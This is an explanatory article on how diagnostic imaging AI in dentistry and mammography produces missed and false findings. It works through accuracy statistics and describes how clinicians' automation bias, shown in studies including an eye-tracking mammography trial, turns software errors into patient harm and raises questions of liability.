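# Clinician over-reliance on diagnostic AI and responsibility for its missed and false findings

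## Diagnostic AI in the clinic and its two kinds of error

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses medical images for signs of disease and shows the results to a clinician. Radiologists use it on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays and CT scans of the head, and dentists use it on X-rays of the teeth. In nearly all of these uses, the clinician interprets the image and signs the result. The software makes two kinds of error, flagging disease where there is none and missing disease that is present. The effect on the patient then depends largely on how the clinician responds to the error.

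A bitewing radiograph is an X-ray that shows the upper and lower side teeth together. Dentists rely on it to find decay where neighbouring teeth touch, and *Intraoral vs. extraoral bitewing radiography for approximal caries detection* still treats it as the standard method for this. Suppose a dentist opens a bitewing on which the software has drawn a box around a healthy upper premolar to mark decay. The software has not marked a molar further back, which has decay beneath its enamel.

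The box gives the dentist something to test. She can enlarge that part of the image, consider whether two tooth surfaces merely overlap there, compare an earlier radiograph, examine the tooth and reject the mark. If she accepts it, she may drill into sound enamel, which does not grow back. But nothing on the screen points her to the decay in the molar. To find it, she has to search every surface as carefully as if she had no software, while the only box on the screen draws her attention elsewhere. Visual examination will seldom reveal it. *In Vivo Comparison of Laser Fluorescence, Near-Infrared Transillumination, and Conventional Methods*, a study of decay between teeth, reported that visual examination found only 7.5% of the lesions. Radiographs have limits too. The *ORCA-EFCD consensus report on clinical recommendation for caries diagnosis* lists overlapping surfaces in crowded mouths,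 a two-dimensional view, and a low to moderate ability to reveal early decay between teeth.

The box on the healthy premolar is a false positive, or false alarm, and the unmarked molar is a false negative, or miss. A system's error profile describes how often and where it makes each kind of error.

### What the software is for

The dental software in this example scores each suspicious area and marks it with a prompt, such as a box or an outline, if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold produces more prompts, both correct and incorrect. The US rule on such software, *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*, archived in AGORA, covers tooth decay on radiographs, breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules. Under that rule, the software does not replace the clinician's own review, sort patients by urgency or recommend a diagnosis. The developer (the company that makes and sells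 the system) must show in tests that clinicians read images better with the software than without it. The developer must also explain in the labelling how clinicians should read images with the software and where it may fail, for instance on poor images or in certain groups of patients.

Other software grades a finding by giving the radiologist information about how suspicious of cancer a lesion on the image looks. The federal rule for such software, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinical user. With grading, unlike marking, a radiologist may see a cancer and then dismiss it because its score is low.

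Triage software changes the order of the worklist. A hospital might run it on every head CT, so that a scan with a suspected bleed moves to the top of the queue or sets off an alert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits the output of this class to triage and notification. A false alarm moves a healthy patient's scan ahead of more urgent ones. A miss leaves a bleeding patient's scan in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist will still read it, perhaps too late. The class began in 2018 with software that notifies stroke teams of a suspected blocked artery in the brain. By June 2026 the FDA had granted 85 further clearances in the class, to 27 manufacturers (Alshahrani, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

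The largest step is to let software clear normal scans. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal ones. Autonomous software separates normal from abnormal images without a radiologist's direct involvement, so no clinician is there to catch the miss if it clears a diseased scan.

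A single clinic can combine these roles, as already happens in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, found three broad ways of fitting software into screening. The software can act as an independent second reader, determine how many humans (if any) read the examination, or annotate the image and leave every decision to the radiologists.

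Marking and other help with interpretation remain the most common uses. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, found AI tools in 75% of UK radiology departments. The share a year earlier was 69%, according to the college's announcement of the results, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The tools supported image interpretation in 58% of departments and prioritised scans in 26%. Checking their output takes time. Among clinical directors whose departments used AI for interpretation, 15% said it had increased workload and 13% said it had reduced it. One radiologist told the college that stroke software slowed their work because its output was often wrong and they then had to explain why in the report.

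American figures are larger, but they count permissions to sell software rather than clinics that use it. Alshahrani counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. Successive versions of one product can each have a separate entry.

### Before, during or after the clinician's own reading

A triage alert reaches the radiologist before she has looked at the scan, so she opens it knowing whether the software has flagged a possible bleed. In a concurrent reading, the software's prompts are on the screen while she reads. The dental company Overjet has clearance for concurrent reading with its software that looks for dark areas around the roots of teeth, a possible sign of infection. Innolitics's copy of the clearance describes the software as a "concurrent read" aid that does not replace the dentist's complete review or clinical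 judgement.

The third arrangement starts with an unaided reading, in which the clinician interprets the image without seeing the software's output. After settling on her findings, she turns on the prompts and goes back to any marked areas she passed over. A miss by the software cannot narrow her first search, because she finishes it before seeing the prompts. She also forms her opinion independently of the output, so any disagreement between them is visible. The protection fails if she then drops a correct finding because no prompt marked it. The arrangement also requires a second look at every image, which a busy department may not want to make time for.

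Radiologists often call this last arrangement "second reader" use, which causes confusion because the phrase has two meanings. *Pulmonary nodules*, a review of lung nodules and their diagnosis, applies it to software that prompts a radiologist to review possible lesions. In breast screening, an independent second reader is software whose result replaces one of the two human opinions. The radiologist in the lung clinic sees every prompt and can reject it immediately, whereas the screening programme needs a procedure for settling disagreements between a radiologist and the software's score.

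### Four outcomes and four measures

Every case the software handles falls into one of four cells.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | True positive: a box on a decayed tooth | False positive: a box on a healthy tooth |
| **No flag** | False negative: a decayed tooth without a box | True negative: a healthy tooth without a box |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Each describes one column of the table, so each starts from patients whose true condition is already known. The clinician instead starts from whether the software flagged a case and wants to know whether that result is right, so she needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, and one minus this share is the false discovery rate. The negative predictive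 value is the share of unflagged cases that are healthy, and one minus this share is the false omission rate.

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. When a disease is rare, the software examines many healthy people and so has more chances to raise a false alarm, as a Knowable Magazine article on AI in radiology explains. Rarity therefore lowers the positive predictive value but raises the negative predictive value, which can look excellent simply because almost everyone is healthy. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, found that high negative predictive values coexisted with reduced sensitivity for subtle abnormalities. It advises clinicians not to rule out significant disease on a negative AI result alone.

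The dental study's results for visual examination illustrate this, although that part of the study involved no software. Visual examination found only 7.5% of the lesions, but its specificity was 100%, so it never marked a healthy surface as diseased. Its positive predictive value was also 100%, its negative predictive value 78.1% and its overall accuracy 78.5%. The last two figures were high, even though the method missed more than nine lesions in ten, because most of the surfaces were healthy. The results imply that about 77% were, so a dentist who declared every surface sound without looking would have been right almost as often.

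All four measures can describe the software alone, the clinician alone or the two together, and the results may differ. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, notes that most studies test the algorithm in isolation. Such studies can show what the software flags, but not what the dentist reading the bitewing will do about the box.

### Automation bias

The argument for pairing a clinician with software depends on the two making different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical case in which software detects 95% of the nodules on a chest CT and radiologists detect 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the 5% that the software misses, but she can do so only if she still examines the scan herself.

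Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* discusses hiring software and quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong output. The dentist makes an omission error if she overlooks the molar because it has no box, and a commission error if she drills the premolar because it has one. Medical students made both kinds of error in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with faulty drug alerts.

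In *Beyond the Apex*, an essay for the American Association of Endodontists, Madern, who teaches oral radiology, worries mostly about errors of commission. She expects newer clinicians to hesitate before challenging a confident-looking AI overlay, even when the other evidence does not fit it. Errors of omission may deserve at least as much concern, because over-reliance is reportedly strongest when the output is that a case is normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. The same article separately describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. These conditions are common in many radiology departments.

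### False alarms and overdiagnosis

Unnecessary treatment can begin without a wrong flag. Suppose software marks normal, overlapping breast tissue on a mammogram, and the radiologist calls the woman back for more images, which show nothing abnormal. The software's mark was a false positive.

Now suppose the software marks a very small, slow-growing cancer in a woman of 84 with severe heart failure. A biopsy confirms the cancer and a surgeon removes it. Two years later she dies of heart failure, long before the tumour could have caused a symptom, so the operation did her no good. This is overdiagnosis, a correct finding of disease that would never have harmed the patient.

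Her case counts as a true positive in the four-cell table. It raises the system's sensitivity and positive predictive value, so a developer could improve both figures by finding more cancers like hers. A second radiologist or a better biopsy would not have helped, because both would have confirmed the cancer. Whether the cancer would ever have harmed her depended on how fast it would grow and how long she would live, which her doctors could only estimate.

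### Who may answer for the harm

If a dentist drills a healthy premolar or leaves a decayed molar untreated, three parties may be held responsible: the clinician, the hospital or practice, and the developer. Madern argues that liability rests entirely with the dentist, because the software holds no dental licence and cannot appear before a dental board. She says dentists should record that they evaluated the findings independently. Her advice on record-keeping is sensible, but her view of liability is one teacher's opinion and leaves out the hospital or practice and the developer.

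A claim against the dentist would normally be for negligence. The patient would have to show that the dentist fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. The practice chose the software, and it may also have set the threshold and decided how much training staff received. Training is often limited. Knowable Magazine reports that more than a quarter of the physicians who answered a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received none on AI. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says that clinicians and hospitals need practical guidance on selecting, implementing and monitoring these tools. The developer designed and tested the system and wrote its warnings. A patient might bring a claim against the developer under product law if, for example, it knew that the software often missed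 decay on back teeth and left that out of the labelling.

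## What published accuracy figures tell a clinician

Studies of diagnostic software usually publish percentages, which are easier to judge when converted back into numbers of teeth. *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* (Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues, 2026) tested Diagnocat, a commercial cloud program that marks suspected decay with a coloured overlay. The study used 100 bitewings from a university dental clinic in Cyprus, showing 1,540 approximal surfaces, the sides of the teeth that face a neighbour. Two experienced university teachers, one in operative dentistry and one in oral radiology, read every film separately and then settled their disagreements. The researchers marked the software against this agreed reading, known as the reference standard. A surface counted as flagged if the software gave decay a probability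 of at least 50%.

The study reported a sensitivity of 73.1%, a specificity of 94.3%, a positive predictive value of 64.7% and a negative predictive value of 96.1%. The experts had found decay on 193 surfaces and judged the other 1,347 sound. The sensitivity therefore corresponds to 141 correct flags and 52 misses, and the specificity to 1,270 sound surfaces correctly left unflagged and 77 false flags.

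| | Decay | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 141 | 77 | 218 |
| **No flag** | 52 | 1,270 | 1,322 |
| **Total** | 193 | 1,347 | 1,540 |

These counts match the paper's table and reproduce both predictive values. The AI was right on 141 of 218 flags, and 1,270 of 1,322 unflagged surfaces were sound.

The software missed 52 decayed surfaces on 100 radiographs, although its negative predictive value was 96.1% and Giannakopoulos and colleagues describe it as highly reliable for excluding disease. The predictive value was high partly because 87.5% of the surfaces were sound to begin with. An unflagged surface had a 3.9% chance of decay, compared with 12.5% for a surface picked at random. That is a useful reduction, but a dentist who examined only the flagged surfaces would still have overlooked more than a quarter of the decay.

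The flags were more informative. A flagged surface had about a 65% chance of decay, up from 12.5% before the flag, but roughly one flag in three was on a sound surface.

The results are also imprecise because they come from only 100 films. The 95% confidence intervals are 65.9% to 79.9% for sensitivity and 57.7% to 71.5% for positive predictive value. The researchers calculated these intervals by resampling whole patients, because surfaces in the same mouth tend to be similar.

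The paper also gives separate results for decay within the enamel and decay that has reached the dentine, the layer beneath. The positive predictive values are much lower, at 42.0% and 39.2%, but the counts look doubtful. The tables list 176 flags for enamel decay and 171 for dentine decay, 347 in all, but the software flagged only 218 surfaces. These totals agree only if 129 surfaces were flagged for both. The main table and both depth tables also each contain exactly 129 errors, which suggests a counting mistake, so the main table is safer to rely on.

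### How common the disease is

Two formulas give the predictive values for any prevalence, meaning the share of surfaces that have decay. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (Se × p) ÷ [(Se × p) + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

Negative predictive value = (Sp × (1 − p)) ÷ [(Sp × (1 − p)) + (1 − Se) × p]

The numerator of the first formula is the share of all surfaces that are decayed and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound but flagged, so it covers all flagged surfaces. The second formula does the same for unflagged surfaces. With the study's prevalence of 12.5%, the formulas give the published values of 64.7% and 96.1%.

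Suppose a dentist uses the same software on patients with healthier teeth, where only 3% of surfaces have decay. Of 10,000 surfaces, 300 are decayed, and the software flags 219 of them. It also flags about 554 of the 9,700 sound surfaces, so about 28% of its 773 flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for 100 films of the size used in the study.

| Surfaces with decay | Flags that are right | Unflagged surfaces that are sound | Misses per 100 films | False flags per 100 films |
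|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 99.1% | 12 | 85 |
| 12.5% (the study) | 65% | 96.1% | 52 | 77 |
| 30% | 85% | 89.1% | 124 | 62 |

The software misses 27% of the decay in every row, including the one with a negative predictive value of 99.1%. A dentist whose patients have little decay can also expect most flags to be wrong, even if the software performs as well as it did in Cyprus.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across groups of patients, but they may differ. If patients with little decay mostly have small, early lesions, the software may miss a larger share of their lesions.

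### Moving the threshold

Researchers disagree about where Diagnocat's 50% threshold came from. Giannakopoulos and colleagues call 50% the platform's default setting. Czyż, Różyło-Kalinowska and colleagues (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging*, 2026) asked the manufacturer, which did not recommend a threshold. They then chose 50% themselves, reasoning that a finding above it is more likely present than absent.

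The Cyprus researchers did not export the probabilities, so nobody can calculate how many false flags a lower threshold would have added on their films for each miss it avoided. An invented example shows the likely trade-off. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 73% to 85% and reduced specificity from 94% to 88%, then on the same 1,540 surfaces the number of missed decayed surfaces would fall by 23, from 52 to 29, and false flags would rise by 85, from 77 to 162. Only half of all flags would then be correct.

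The trade-off looks more even in percentages than in numbers of tooth surfaces. There were about seven sound surfaces for every decayed one, so a one-point change in specificity affected about 13 surfaces, while a one-point change in sensitivity affected only about two. Whether 23 extra findings justify 85 extra false flags depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how long each flag takes to check.

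A published sensitivity is incomplete without its threshold, because changing the threshold can change the result considerably. In *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings*, Al Fartousi, Buscot and Gernhardt (2026) ran Diagnocat on cone-beam CT scans (three-dimensional X-rays of the teeth and jaws) of 358 teeth that had already had root canal treatment. At a threshold of 50%, the software found 69.6% of the canals that the earlier dentist had left untreated. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, it found 97.5%. They chose the best threshold using the same teeth on which they measured the result, so the gain would probably be smaller in new patients.

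### Surfaces, films and patients

The Cyprus study counted surfaces, but a dentist reads a whole film and treats a whole patient. A specificity of 94.3% means that about 5.7% of sound surfaces get a false flag. An average film in the study had about 13.5 sound surfaces, and each of them was another opportunity for error. If false flags occur independently, so that one on the premolar makes one on the molar neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one on the film is:

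1 − 0.943^13.5 ≈ 55%

For a patient with two such films, one for each side of the mouth, the chance of at least one false flag rises to about 80%. So software that correctly classifies 94% of sound surfaces could still flag a sound surface in most patients.

Sensitivity can change just as much with the unit of counting. If a film shows three decayed surfaces and the software has a 73% chance of flagging each one, then, again assuming independence, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one but only a 39% chance of flagging all three. A study that counts the film as a success after one correct flag would report high sensitivity, though two lesions may be missed and left untreated.

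Published results show the same effect. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation* (Howait and Al-Habib, 2026) reviews software for detecting periapical lesions, areas of bone damage around the tip of a root that are usually caused by infection, on cone-beam CT. In one study it covers, by Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, of 134 molars, specificity was 79.9% for individual roots but 65.2% for whole teeth. A molar has several roots, and a false flag on any one of them counts against the tooth. Sensitivity was higher for whole teeth, at 93.8% compared with 86.2% for roots.

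The independence assumption is probably wrong. *AI-Based Detection of Dental Features on CBCT* (Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately Diagnocat recorded missing teeth and existing dental work, such as fillings and crowns, on 147 scans. Accuracy for individual teeth was above 99% for most features, but only 82.3% of scans had an error-free report, so nearly one patient in five had at least one mistake in the chart.

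Nine scans contained 39 of the 56 errors. If the errors had fallen at random, only about 68% of the scans would have had none. The software performed worse on teeth with more than one feature. It missed 0.31% of fillings on teeth with nothing else to record and 2.29% on teeth with several features.

This study tested the recognition of dental work, which is easier than finding disease. But if false decay flags cluster in the same way, fewer than 55% of bitewings will have one, and those that do will often have several. The average error rate may then be far too low an estimate for a patient with a heavily restored mouth.

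### Where the errors cluster

Howait and Al-Habib combined the results of seven studies that gave complete counts for periapical lesions. Average sensitivity was 88.2% and average specificity 85.1%, but these averages are a poor guide to accuracy in any particular clinic. The 95% prediction region, an estimate of where a new study's results might fall, ran from 51% to 98% for sensitivity and from 46% to 97% for specificity. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Lesions were more common in many of the datasets than in ordinary practice, and only one of the newly developed models was tested on scans from several outside centres.

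Different thresholds do not seem to explain the spread, because studies in the review with higher sensitivity also tended to have higher specificity. Lowering the threshold alone would have raised sensitivity but reduced specificity. Some combinations of software and patients gave more accurate results than others, because the software was better or the patients were easier to diagnose.

Diagnocat missed very small lesions most often. In the study by Al Fartousi and colleagues, it detected 33.6% of lesions less than 1 mm across but at least 80% of those measuring 1 to 5 mm. *Detection of Periapical Lesions Using Artificial Intelligence*, a narrative review, reports a similar pattern for the same platform, with detection rates of 64.9% for lesions under 3 mm, 96.8% for those of 3 to 5 mm and 92.9% for larger ones. A single sensitivity figure therefore depends heavily on how many tiny lesions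 the researchers included, and it will overstate the chance of catching disease at its earliest stage, when a dentist might most want help.

False flags were more common in root-filled teeth and upper second molars. They also appeared beside implants, near the maxillary sinus (the air space above the upper back teeth) and at the mental foramen (a natural opening for a nerve in the lower jaw). Metal and filling material distort nearby parts of the scan, and the sinus and foramen are dark areas that can look like bone loss. Howait and Al-Habib report that in root-filled molars scanned after treatment, only 54% of flags were correct.

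A dentist looking at a dark area above a root-filled upper molar should rely on the specificity for teeth like that one rather than the average specificity of 85.1%, but many studies do not publish specificity at that level of detail. Howait and Al-Habib ask future researchers to report results separately by lesion size, jaw, tooth type and whether the root has a filling.

### Gaps in the figures

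Accuracy figures cover only the findings that researchers chose to test. Giannakopoulos and colleagues left out decay on the biting surfaces and decay beside existing fillings, so the 96.1% negative predictive value does not apply to either. Software may also have no category for a disease. Al Fartousi and colleagues wanted to test Diagnocat on twelve findings in root-treated teeth but could assess only seven. The software had no output category for four of the others, including resorption (in which the body dissolves part of the tooth) and broken instrument fragments. It gave every tooth a zero probability of having the fifth, a lesion on the side of the root.

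The researchers also excluded 25 of 383 eligible teeth from the main results because the same software failed to recognise them as teeth. Czyż and colleagues compared Diagnocat with one expert's reading of 45 examinations. The software had produced no entry for 23 locations, and the expert had recorded a problem at 22 of them. The researchers counted these as misses, but a dentist could easily mistake a missing entry for a normal result. Dentists need to know whether the software examined a tooth and found nothing or never assessed it.

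Local patients and equipment can also change the results. The Cyprus films came from one clinic and one model of X-ray machine. The researchers also excluded children's films and films on which neighbouring teeth overlapped, although overlap is a common reason for doubt about a bitewing. Hadzic, Urschler and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a Periapical Lesion Detection CNN on a Clinically Representative CBCT Dataset*, ran an existing program for periapical lesions on 195 new scans from routine practice, with more missing teeth and with implants and restorations. Sensitivity fell from 97.1% in the original evaluation to 86.7%, and specificity from 88.0% to 84.3%. About one tooth in ten had a lesion, so these results imply that only about 38% of flags on teeth were right. The program also marked lesions at 42 places where there was no tooth.

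Software updates create a similar problem. Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested one fixed version of Diagnocat and note that later versions may perform differently. Kazimierczak and colleagues processed all their scans within eleven days in April 2025 so that the software would not change during the study. A dentist who buys a cloud service may be using a newer version than the one tested, and its threshold or typical errors may have changed. Even if average accuracy improved, results could be worse for a particular kind of tooth.

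The reference standard can be wrong too. The two experts in Cyprus initially disagreed about 62 of the 1,540 surfaces. If one expert's first reading had been the reference standard, the other's sensitivity would have been 80% or 87%, depending on whose reading was used. Diagnocat's 73.1% looks less poor beside those figures, although the experts raised far fewer false alarms. Nobody examined the teeth under a microscope, so any decay the experts couldn't see on the film counted as sound enamel and is not among the 52 misses.

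A better test can show the size of this problem. In *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, cone-beam CT showed lesions at the roots of 121 teeth, and clinicians reading ordinary radiographs of the same teeth identified 79. If their reading had been the reference standard, the other 42 teeth would have counted as healthy. Software's correct detection of any of those lesions would then have counted as a false positive, and a miss as a true negative.

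None of the 18 studies in Howait and Al-Habib's review examined automation bias. The review's pooled sensitivity is for software working alone, so it cannot show how many lesions a dentist will find with the output on the screen, or whether the dentist will stop looking for lesions because of it.

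## Missed findings and the clinician's narrowed search

An unflagged mammogram, like an unflagged tooth surface, is less likely than average to show disease, so a radiologist has some reason to relax. Suppose that 4 women in every 1,000 have cancer, and that the software flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women's mammograms. It leaves about 897 mammograms unflagged, of which 0.4 on average show cancer. The chance of cancer is therefore about 1 in 2,200 for an unflagged mammogram, compared with 1 in 250 overall. But some unflagged mammograms still show cancer, and the software doesn't distinguish them from the others.

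### From a clean screen to a missed cancer

Suppose this woman's cancer is a small, faint mass near the chest wall. The absence of prompts can affect the radiologist's reading at several points, starting before she looks at the breast, when it lowers her expectation of finding anything.

People miss more targets when the targets are rare. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, made this point about North American screening, where he took 0.4% as the share of women with disease. He was discussing software that removes likely normal cases from the worklist, but the effect should also apply to a radiologist who knows that unflagged mammograms rarely show cancer. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the researcher Jessie Gommers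 similarly says that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases.

A low expectation of finding anything then shortens the search. The eye sees fine detail only in a small area, so the radiologist moves her gaze across the breast in a series of pauses, called fixations. The search has no natural endpoint, so she stops when she judges that another look is unlikely to reveal anything. If she expected to find nothing, she will probably reach that judgement sooner, and she may move on to the next woman's images before her gaze has reached the chest wall.

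A prompt elsewhere in the breast can have a similar effect. *Why we still miss breast cancers* warns that in complex cases with several findings, the more conspicuous ones may draw attention away from small but important abnormalities. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an extreme example from lung imaging. Researchers asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules on CT scans and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. About 83% failed to notice it. The result shows that experts can miss a large, visible object when their attention is on a different task, but it is little guide to how often radiologists miss cancers, because they don't look for gorillas in scans.

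The radiologist may also look straight at the mass and decide that it is normal tissue. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* distinguishes this way of missing a cancer from a search that never finds the abnormality. An absent prompt could encourage the radiologist to dismiss what she sees, because a faint density that would have worried her if she were working alone seems less worrying when the software has not marked it.

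Two studies of mammogram grading support this. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI output and gave their reasons for any change. BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. When residents changed their confidence but not the grade, they mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests that this may be passive reassurance, in which confidence rises without a fresh look at the image.

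*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with 15 tasks, found that radiologists' grading errors followed the software's in size and direction, so they tended to grade a breast too low when the software did. They had a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis after a correct suggestion and a 72% chance of a wrong diagnosis after an incorrect one. Their experience with the task or with AI tools made no significant difference, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave partial protection.

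A longer search would help a radiologist find a cancer she never looked at, but it would do little for one she saw and dismissed.

### Earlier detection software

Radiologists had this problem long before the current generation of AI. Developers of computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that put prompts on mammograms, wanted readers to overlook fewer cancers, and they had good reason to think prompts would help. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* reports that researchers reviewed the previous screening films of women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds and found signs of an abnormality in 16% to 27% of cases. A prompt there might have made the reader look again.

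Prompts can also increase misses. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports two experiments on the search for rare cancers. Some participants saw the CAD cues from the start, as in concurrent reading. Others first searched unaided, then confirmed or changed their answer. This second group missed fewer cancers overall without raising more false alarms.

When the cues were correct, participants missed 6% of cancers if they saw the cues early and 11% if they searched first. Since early cues led to more misses overall, they must have increased misses on trials where the software gave no cue or a wrong one.

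CAD nevertheless spread widely in the United States, where regulators approved it and insurers paid for it. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. He blames how the profession evaluated and deployed CAD and how radiologists read alongside it. He may be right, but a finding of no average benefit does not show whether the software found too little or the radiologists searched less.

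### Fourteen cancers that the software missed

To distinguish those explanations, researchers have to look at the software's misses separately. Taib, Partridge and colleagues did this in *Automation bias in action*, a pilot study published in full in *Radiology* on July 14, 2026. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with prompts from Lunit, a commercial program that scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100. It displayed a prompt for any region scoring 10 or more. Pathology results or three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

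The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14, and it had flagged 14 of the 20 women without cancer. The table shows how the readers' results and eye movements changed on the cases that the software got wrong.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
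| 14 cancers the AI missed | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 14 healthy women the AI flagged | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women the AI flagged | Length of a fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

Each group had only 14 cases, so the percentages represent small numbers of women. The median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers without the software but only 5 or 6 with it. Of the 14 healthy women, the median reader correctly cleared 3 without the software and 5 or 6 with it.

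Accounts of the study disagree about the last row. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the conference abstract and the paper itself report them for the healthy women with false flags. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the paper's description of "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false positive] prompts". According to the paper, correct output from the software did not change how readers fixated.

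Fewer fixations on the missed cancers are consistent with a narrowed search, but the change was very small. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms without prompts. In that time, a fall from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second amounts to less than one fixation. Yet the median reader missed four or five of the ten cancers found without AI. Losing one fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but this seems unlikely to explain so many misses. Readers probably also dismissed some cancers they had looked at, and an average fixation rate cannot show how many.

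In another passage that Hall quotes, the paper says that the software had "failed to highlight the correct area" in these cases. That could also describe a mammogram with a prompt in the wrong place, so some of the loss may have come from clinicians being distracted by a wrong prompt rather than reassured by the absence of one.

The results for healthy women are more surprising, because the software's false flags were associated with fewer false alarms by the readers. Taib and colleagues conclude that human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions. One of their examples, a healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts scoring 35, 35 and 10, allows another explanation. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Scores of 10 and 35 are low on a scale that runs to 100, so readers may have taken them as a sign that the breast was probably normal.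 If so, they were relying on the software here too, and the reliance that led them to miss cancers also helped them avoid recalling some healthy women.

AuntMinnie also reports that reading times rose with the number of prompts, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more. The difference does not show that the absence of prompts made anyone read faster, because the times come from different mammograms, and a complicated mammogram may both attract more prompts and take longer to read.

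Taib and colleagues advise vendors to choose algorithms and thresholds that minimize false negatives without adding prompts, because more prompts were associated with longer reading times. But a lower threshold would normally add prompts, and the threshold in their study was already 10 out of 100. Vendors would probably need better software to do both.

### Weaknesses in the design

The study had only ten readers, all using one company's software. The fall in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the test compared each reader's two rounds on the same 14 cancers, so it does not show how much the fall would vary with a different set.

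Every reader also worked without AI first and with AI second. Remembering the cases should have helped in the second round, so memory would tend to hide the fall in sensitivity rather than cause it. A change in the readers' willingness to recall women is harder to rule out. If they had become less willing by the second round, perhaps because they were tired of the test, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is what happened. The researchers could have tested for this by giving half the readers the AI round first. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this explanation, since a general loss of interest should also have changed fixations on the correctly marked cases.

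The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and it found only 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%. Yan Chen, who led the research team, had earlier tested AI on two other sets of 60 difficult cases, where its sensitivity was about 91%, according to Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography*. The later set therefore contained far more misses than a clinic should expect. The researchers had little choice if they wanted to study misses, because by the figures at the start of this section, a radiologist would have to read about 35,000 mammograms to encounter 14 cancers that the software had missed.

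It is unclear whether the loss would be larger or smaller in a clinic. Cancer was present in two-thirds of the test cases, compared with less than 1% in screening, so the readers had much more reason to keep looking. Readers who noticed that the software was often wrong may also have trusted it less than they would a reliable product. If so, the study understates the problem. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna who wrote an accompanying editorial, worries that even experienced radiologists who are used to software performing well might not notice if an update changed its performance. On the other hand, the readers in the study had little experience of reading with AI and might learn with practice where it tends to fail.

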